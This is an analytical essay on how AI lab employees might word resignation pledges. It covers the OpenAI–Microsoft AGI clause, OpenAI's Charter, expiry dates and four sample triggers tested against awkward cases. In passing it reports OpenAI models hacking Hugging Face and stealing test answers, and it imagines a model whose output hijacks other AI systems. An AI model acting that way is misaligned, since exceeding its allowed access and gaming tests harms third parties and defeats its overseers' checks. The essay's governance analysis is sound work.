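For nearly seven years, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which is much vaguer than any term in SB 53. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) follows the condition in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starting in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

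The restriction had a purpose beyond money. It left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that would be better for humanity, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. But OpenAI's published definition of AGI was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and nobody had specified which work counted or how to measure performance. Billions of dollars could depend on how those questions were answered, and the two companies had opposite interests in the outcome.

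In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total (quoted in Willison).

That is less precise than it looks, because judging a system's "ability to generate" money requires a forecast. A system might have the ability years before it earns the money, or appear to have it and then fall short. The figure also measures earnings rather than general intelligence. A chatbot with enough advertisers might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work, while a system that did outperform them might earn much less if rivals sold similar ones cheaply.

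In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if OpenAI had built AGI by then. The panel reduced the risk that OpenAI alone would decide whether it had built AGI, and the fixed dates limited how much depended on the panel. However, OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, and Microsoft's announcement didn't explain how the experts would recognise it.

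The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. But on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement didn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the condition no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

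The companies ended up with dates that anyone can apply, but the dates are unrelated to the reason for the original restriction. Not For Private Gain regretted that Microsoft's rights already extended to AGI under the October terms. The signatories of a pledge can't use fixed dates, because a promise to resign in 2030 whatever the lab does would give the lab no reason to be careful. They also can't rewrite their condition every year or two, as the companies did.

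### Stating the purpose

Drafters can explain why a trigger exists, so that readers can use the reason to interpret unclear words. OpenAI did this in its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles. It feared that AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

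Suppose such a rival appears, and OpenAI lends it some researchers but keeps training its own models at full speed. It is debatable from the words alone whether OpenAI has stopped competing. The stated purpose helps, because the race continues if both companies keep training at full speed. But OpenAI could also use the purpose to escape the promise, by arguing that both projects had plenty of time for safety work and so there was no race to stop. Drafters of a pledge could block that argument by letting the purpose extend the trigger to doubtful cases but never excuse a case that the text plainly covers.

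The numerical example adds less, because OpenAI called it typical and so would not have to use that number in any given case. Nobody can look up the probability that a company will build AGI within two years. The example also applies only to how close the rival is, and leaves "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" undefined. Even if every forecaster put the probability at 90%, OpenAI could refuse to help on the ground that the rival had the wrong values.

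It is hard to tell whether the promise still stands. A copy of the Charter saved in June 2026 still contains it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewed commitment, but pointed out that the promise was not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

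Six months later, OpenAI's chief executive published a new list of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which left out the promise to stop competing. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected that it would at times have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because Altman neither mentioned nor withdrew the promise. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm whether it remained committed to the promise and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress".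 A company could believe that and still agree to stop competing near the end, but the emphasis is very different from the Charter's.

### Expiry dates

OpenAI could leave the promise in this uncertain state partly because it never had a deadline to renew or withdraw it. An expiry date sets such a deadline. Congress gave section 702, the surveillance power discussed earlier, an expiry date, and had to vote on it again in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It renewed the power each time, but opponents had a chance to demand changes.

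A review date is weaker, because the old text stays in force if nobody acts. OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it would review the document at least once a year and update it if necessary. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the company had not updated it for 17 months. OpenAI had also planned to revise the framework before any model reached "Critical" capability, but designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity without doing so. By then it had promised an update, but was improvising safeguards for Astra in the meantime. If the framework's permission to train new models had expired after a year, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to finish the revision on time.

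An expiry date in a pledge protects signatories from having to resign over an obsolete benchmark score or compute threshold. But if everyone's promise ends on 31 December, managers can postpone a doubtful release until January. Drafters could avoid a common deadline by letting each promise last a year from the day its signatory made it. The pledge would still lose people who were too busy to sign again, as it does when its wording is revised.

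It may be better to let only the figures expire. For example, a pledge could be triggered if the lab releases a model above a certain score without an outside review. After 18 months the score would lapse, and the review requirement would apply to every new model. The pledge would become stricter if nobody updated it, so signatories who found that too strict would have to propose a new figure. Similarly, from 2027 SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the technical definition of a frontier model, but the law requires no such review of its figures for deaths and damage.

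### Which parts to make precise

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises governments to begin with broad principles for frontier AI, such as requiring that systems be safe and secure, and to make the requirements more specific over time. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor labs' compliance while governments urgently built up their own expertise. The right level of detail can also vary between requirements, and some could be specific rules from the start. The chapter considers nine safety practices separately, including model evaluations and the security of model weights.

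Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven stated assumptions and accept that more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Several of the assumptions also hold for a pledge: the risks are poorly understood and change fast, many safety practices are still new, and labs' incentives differ from the public interest.

Other assumptions fit pledges less well. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but many signatories build the models and know how the lab tests them, so employees may be able to write workable rules sooner than a government could. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can handle uncertainty about what a regulator will require. Under a pledge, much of the uncertainty about what is required falls on individual employees, who have no legal department and may depend on their salary.

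A regulator can also publish a principle, see how companies respond and issue rules later. Signatories to a pledge are bound by the text they signed, but drafters can still follow the advice to treat each requirement separately. Labs already know how to give an outside evaluator a model before release, so drafters can write a rule about that now. Labs know much less about how to supervise models that do their own research, so open wording may be the best drafters can manage there. If the pledge has an expiry date, drafters can use each renewal to move requirements from the open part to the list once most people agree on them.

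### Do hybrids collapse into one form?

Carefully combining precise and open wording would be wasted effort if the people applying it always turned it back into something simpler. Schauer argues in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that rules and standards become more alike in use. People add exceptions to a rule when it gives bad results, and they develop tests and sub-rules for a standard when they tire of weighing everything afresh.

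In Clermont's history of preliminary injunctions, which courts issue before a trial, the test has moved back and forth between open and precise. Judges originally had almost unlimited discretion. In recent decades, courts first required four separate yes-or-no conditions, then began to balance the four against one another on a sliding scale. Later some courts tried to make the test precise again by listing alternative combinations of facts that would justify an injunction, an attempt Clermont considers hopeless. He also notes that the method for deciding which state's or country's law governs a dispute has moved from rules to standards and may be moving back.

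Courts changed these tests over many cases. A pledge may be triggered only once, but signatories also apply its trigger each time they decide that something the lab did fails to meet it. If a lab releases 15 models a year and the pledge isn't triggered for three years, signatories will have let 45 releases pass. An open trigger can become more fixed over those years, because "reckless" may come to mean worse than anything signatories have already accepted. A precise trigger can become looser as signatories allow exceptions. For example, the lab might ship an urgent repair without a report, which everyone sensibly ignores, and then a less urgent one, until nobody expects a report for anything the lab calls a repair.

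Signatories to a pledge are also under pressure mostly in one direction. They stand to lose by deciding that a trigger has been met, so they have a motive to accept new exceptions and to leave a residual clause unused. Courts might drift towards a mixture of rule and standard, but signatories are more likely to favour whatever reading lets them stay at work.

Some hybrids can work better than others when signatories are reluctant to enforce a pledge. In a list with a residual clause, or a rule with an anti-avoidance clause, the open wording only adds cases, so the precise part still applies if nobody dares to use the open part. In a rebuttable presumption, the open wording removes cases, and signatories who accept every excuse will end up with no trigger. Drafters who need exceptions should therefore word them narrowly, for instance by excusing only a repair that fixes a known flaw and adds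 no new abilities. Signatories can also tell the lab in writing why they excused a particular breach, so that managers can't treat their silence as permission for the next one.

None of this prevents signatories from interpreting a trigger loosely when they have to act on it. A signatory could treat the missing report as a technicality even if no exceptions had been made before. The more open wording there is around the rule, the easier it is to find a respectable argument for staying at the lab. This is a reason to use plain factual terms for the breach that signatories think is most likely, and to put the open wording in a separate clause that can't be used to excuse that breach.

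## How would the same pledge read in each form, and which version holds up?

Employees who fear that their lab will release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could word a pledge in several ways. The four hypothetical versions below all commit the signer to resigning within 30 days and differ only in the trigger.

A is an open standard:

> I will resign within 30 days if the lab engages in reckless deployment of a dangerous AI model.

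B is a rule with a date, a named finding and a named safeguard:

> From 1 January 2027, I will resign within 30 days if the Novice Test (version 1) shows that a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon and the lab releases that model to customers before an outside evaluator confirms in writing that the lab's filters block such help.

C adds a residual clause and an anti-avoidance clause to B:

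> From 1 January 2027, I will resign within 30 days if the lab releases to customers a model that, according to the Novice Test (version 1), can help an amateur build a biological weapon, before an outside evaluator confirms in writing that the lab's filters block such help. The same applies if the lab does anything else that creates a comparable danger without a comparable outside check. Giving outsiders equivalent access under any other name counts as release to customers.

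D turns B into a rebuttable presumption, with a stated purpose and a twelve-month life:

> The purpose of this pledge is to stop AI from helping amateurs build biological weapons, and unclear words should be read in light of that purpose. I will resign within 30 days if the lab releases to customers a model that the Novice Test (version 1) finds able to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and does so before an outside evaluator confirms in writing that the lab's filters block such help. I do not have to resign if the lab proves within 14 days that the filters worked. This pledge expires twelve months after I sign it.

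The Novice Test is invented, but the rest of B resembles what labs already do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards for such models include classifiers (the "filters" in B), which are programs that screen requests and answers. No real test could replace the Novice Test, because Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

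B mentions a safeguard as well as a finding because dangerous capabilities have become common, and a trigger based on capability alone would fire at nearly every major release. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.3-Codex* report that it treated the model as High in biology, like its other recent models, and released it with the matching safeguards.

### Six awkward cases

In each case, unless noted otherwise, the model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the lab has switched on filters that no outsider has checked.

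1. The lab gives the model away to a hundred thousand people and calls it a "research preview".
2. The lab keeps the model to itself and lets it run research on the company's own computers.
3. The lab has replaced the Novice Test with a better test. The model never took the old one, and the new one reveals the danger.
4. The model is useless for biology, but safety staff find that text it writes can take control of other companies' AI systems when they read it. Nobody has a defence, and managers release the model anyway.
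5. The filters work very well, but the evaluator's letter arrives three days after the release.
6. A government orders the lab to release the model before the evaluator has finished.

In the table, "fires" means that nearly all signatories who know the facts and read the text honestly would agree that they have to resign. "Disputed" means that reasonable signatories could disagree about whether they have to.

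| Case | What the authors would want | A: open standard | B: rule | C: rule with open clauses | D: presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Research preview" | Fires | Disputed | Does not fire | Fires | Disputed |
| Internal use only | Fires | Disputed | Does not fire | Disputed | Does not fire |
| New test | Fires | Disputed | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |
| Unforeseen harm | Fires | Fires | Does not fire | Disputed | Does not fire |
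| Crossed on paper, strong safeguards | Does not fire | Does not fire | Fires | Fires | Does not fire |
| Government order | Depends on why they signed | Disputed | Fires | Fires | Fires |

### The preview and the internal model

B doesn't cover the preview because people who pay nothing and sign no contract are hardly customers. Its drafters might borrow a better definition from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), under which a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A pledge needs this kind of exception, or the lab would break it by giving the model to the outside evaluator. But the lab could then argue that it launched the preview to evaluate the model, and signatories would have to decide whether evaluation was the primary purpose.

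C avoids that question because it depends on access, and a hundred thousand preview users can do much the same things as customers. Under D, signatories could argue that "customers" is unclear and that counting the preview users fits the stated purpose better. Under A, the lab has a respectable defence, because a limited preview can be a genuine precaution that helps find flaws before a full launch.

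In the internal case, A is ambiguous because "deployment" has more than one meaning. Under SB 53, a lab deploys a model only when it gives a third party access, and the law covers extensive internal use separately. Anthropic, however, uses the phrase "internally deployed models". Two signatories could therefore agree that the lab had been reckless but disagree about whether it had deployed a model.

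C depends on whether a model inside the company creates a danger comparable to a release. That danger was easier to deny before July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that one of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Still, stolen test answers are far less dangerous than a biological weapon, so a signatory could reasonably treat the two differently.

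Drafters who worry about internal use should therefore name it in the pledge. They could use a phrase from Anthropic's policy, in which the company promises that its published risk reports will cover any model it deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Staff might be able to check for such use, because Anthropic also promises to share the final, unredacted reports with at least 200 employees.

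### New tests and new dangers

Labs do replace tests. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had tested its models' autonomy with different tasks from the placeholder ones in its policy. It thought the new tasks gave stronger evidence, but conceded that the policy did not make clear whether it should also have amended the text. A lab can also replace the whole document that a pledge refers to. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

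C still works when a new test replaces the old one. The weapon and the lack of an outside check are the same, so the lab would find it hard to deny that the danger is comparable. D's statement of purpose doesn't help here, because "Novice Test (version 1)" is unambiguous. But D's error lasts no longer than the promise, whereas B could keep referring to an abandoned test for years.

The unforeseen harm is the case that most favours A. Managers knew about a grave danger, had no defence against it and went ahead, which is reckless by almost any definition. B and D cover only biological weapons. Under C, signatories must decide whether hijacked software is comparable to a biological weapon, and they might disagree until they learn whether the hijacked systems run hospitals or online shops. Anthropic's own policy avoids this kind of gap by using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning instead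 of a statutory definition, but readers must then work out what the plain meaning is.

### A late letter

B and C would require people to resign because a letter came three days late. Such lapses may be fairly common. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it listed four ways it had failed to follow the exact wording. For instance, the policy mentioned a sixfold safety buffer, but the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish it. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Although the company was assessing its own conduct, hardly anyone would give up a job over most of them.

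D gives the right result for the late letter because the letter proves that the filters worked. The same excuse is a problem in an ordinary breach, when the lab sells the model and no letter arrives, because the lab can nearly always offer its own test results as proof.

### An order from the government

Employees who signed to influence the lab gain little by resigning over a release the lab could not refuse, but those who signed because they would not take part in such a release have the same reason to leave no matter who ordered it. Both groups may well have signed the same pledge.

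The case is realistic. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. A senior defence official told Axios that the idea would be to make Anthropic adapt its model without any safeguards (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). It isn't certain that the law would have allowed this. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. So an order may leave a lab some choice, if only whether to fight it in court.

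The government can also order a lab to withhold a model. In June, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the government put export controls on them, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

B, C and D are all triggered because none of them mentions governments. Whether A is triggered is disputed, since an official order might justify a risk that would otherwise be reckless. The drafters can settle the matter by adding either "whether or not a government orders it" or "unless a court has upheld a government's order". If they can't agree which to add, they will at least discover the disagreement before anyone's job depends on it.

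### Whether the lab has made the finding

The table makes B look better than it is by assuming that everyone accepts the test's finding. In July, signatories would not have had that agreement about OpenAI's models. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

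After the attack on Hugging Face, the founder of the Midas Project told Nolan that the models had crossed the line on a plain reading of the definition. But he accepted that OpenAI might dispute this, because the flaws the models had used might not be severe enough. That objection concerns only the first half of the definition, but under the second half OpenAI could still argue about whether the attack was new and the target well defended.

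OpenAI handled its next model differently. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. B could use the same phrase and apply whenever the lab cannot rule out that a model could help an amateur. It would then apply sooner, and the lab would need evidence of safety to avoid triggering it. But it would also produce more false alarms, particularly for a new model that the lab has only begun to test.

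### Which wording to choose

If a right answer scores 1, a dispute ½ and a wrong answer 0, then over the five cases in which the authors' wishes are clear, A scores 3.5, C 3, D 1.5 and B 0. A, the open standard, scores highest only because awkward cases suit it. In an ordinary breach, B and C apply immediately, while under A the lab will say that its own checks were enough, and signatories will argue about it. The lab's test results lead to a dispute under D too.

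If ordinary breaches make up a share w of all the situations that arise, and the five awkward cases divide the rest equally, the average scores are

A: 0.7 − 0.2w

B: w

C: 0.6 + 0.4w

D: 0.3 + 0.2w

C scores higher than A once ordinary breaches exceed a sixth of the total. B scores higher than A only once they exceed about 58%, and D always scores lower than A. These scores are crude, because missing a dangerous release is much worse than resigning over a late letter. They may also give too much credit for disputes, which will often end with everyone staying at work. If disputes always end that way, A and C both get 2 out of 5 in the awkward cases, and C scores higher overall if ordinary breaches are possible at all.

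C's one clear error is the late letter, and an excuse similar to D's would fix it. The drafters could add "unless the evaluator confirms within 14 days that the filters worked from the first day" after "such help". C would then score 4 out of 5 and beat A whatever the share of ordinary breaches. Unlike under D's excuse, the evaluator would decide whether the condition was met, so the lab couldn't satisfy it with its own results. The change would lengthen the text from 75 words to 90.

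The drawback of this repair is that the lab could release a model before the evaluator reports and hope for a good result within two weeks. If the filters don't work, the public will have had the model for that long. That may be too long for biological weapons, and a three-day grace period would still excuse a late letter.

### Few signatories or many

Eight people on the same team can meet the morning after a release and decide whether it was reckless. Drafting also takes more of each person's time in a small group. The 300 hours in the earlier example come to 37.5 hours each for eight people, but one hour each for 300. A small group therefore has good reason to use a pledge as short as A, provided the lab would struggle to replace its members. Otherwise B is safer, because the lab might ignore a vague threat.

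Several hundred people can't settle the meaning of a doubtful word in an informal conversation, so they need to centre their pledge on the rule in B and add C's open clauses for cases the rule misses. If they work at different labs, they should also avoid naming a test that only one lab uses. The outside evaluator's confirmation is easier to share across labs, and they could require it for every new model. That requirement would cover many harmless models, but no one would have to compare one lab's biology test with another's.

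### A mild action or a costly one

People are far more willing to sign something that requires little sacrifice. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi (2026) quotes a count of signatures on the July letter that asked the US government to help pace AI development.

| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Employees, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
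| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed, though they would presumably be slower to join a walkout against their own management. Nobody knows how many signatories would promise to resign. If one in ten did, the pledge would have about 55 signatories at Anthropic, 35 at OpenAI and 20 at Google, so no lab would reach a participation threshold of 60. A pledge that requires a large personal sacrifice is therefore likely to attract few signatories.

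Cost also determines how sure people need to be before they act. Let c be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and H the net loss from failing to act on a real breach. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the breach is real exceeds

c / (c + H).

Suppose H is 100. If signatories lose 1 by sending a public letter, they should send it once they are about 1% sure that a release was reckless. If they lose 25 from a two-week stoppage, they need to be 20% sure, and if they lose 150 by resigning, they need to be 60% sure. A signatory who is 50% sure should therefore join the stoppage but not resign.

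An open trigger like A, which often leaves people in that state of doubt, is good enough for a letter or a short stoppage. Resignation requires a trigger closer to B. One pledge can include both by giving each part of C its own response. Signatories would resign if the lab broke the rule about the evaluator, but would stop work for two weeks if its action fell only under the residual clause. Those who doubted that hijacked software was comparable to a biological weapon would then have much less to lose by deferring to their colleagues. A stoppage would also give the lab time to fix the problem while the people best able to help still worked there.

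### A short life or a long one

B works best in a pledge that lasts three months and concerns one release. In August 2026, OpenAI employees could have named Astra in the pledge and promised to act if the company released it without some of the security controls OpenAI had just listed. A new test or an unforeseen danger would have been unlikely to make the text obsolete in so short a time, and the pledge would not have needed a residual clause, which might put people off signing.

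Over a longer period, anything the pledge names is likely to change. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, a revision about every four months. A twelve-month pledge that named the current version would have outlasted that version unless it was signed in the first four weeks of that period. Many revisions were small, but Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, three months after replacing the whole policy.

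A pledge meant to last several years therefore needs C's residual clause and should name as few tests and documents as possible. An expiry date like D's also helps if enough people will sign again. California law requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If signatories renew their pledge a month or two after their lab's annual review, they can compare it with the lab's new text and replace any test the lab has dropped.
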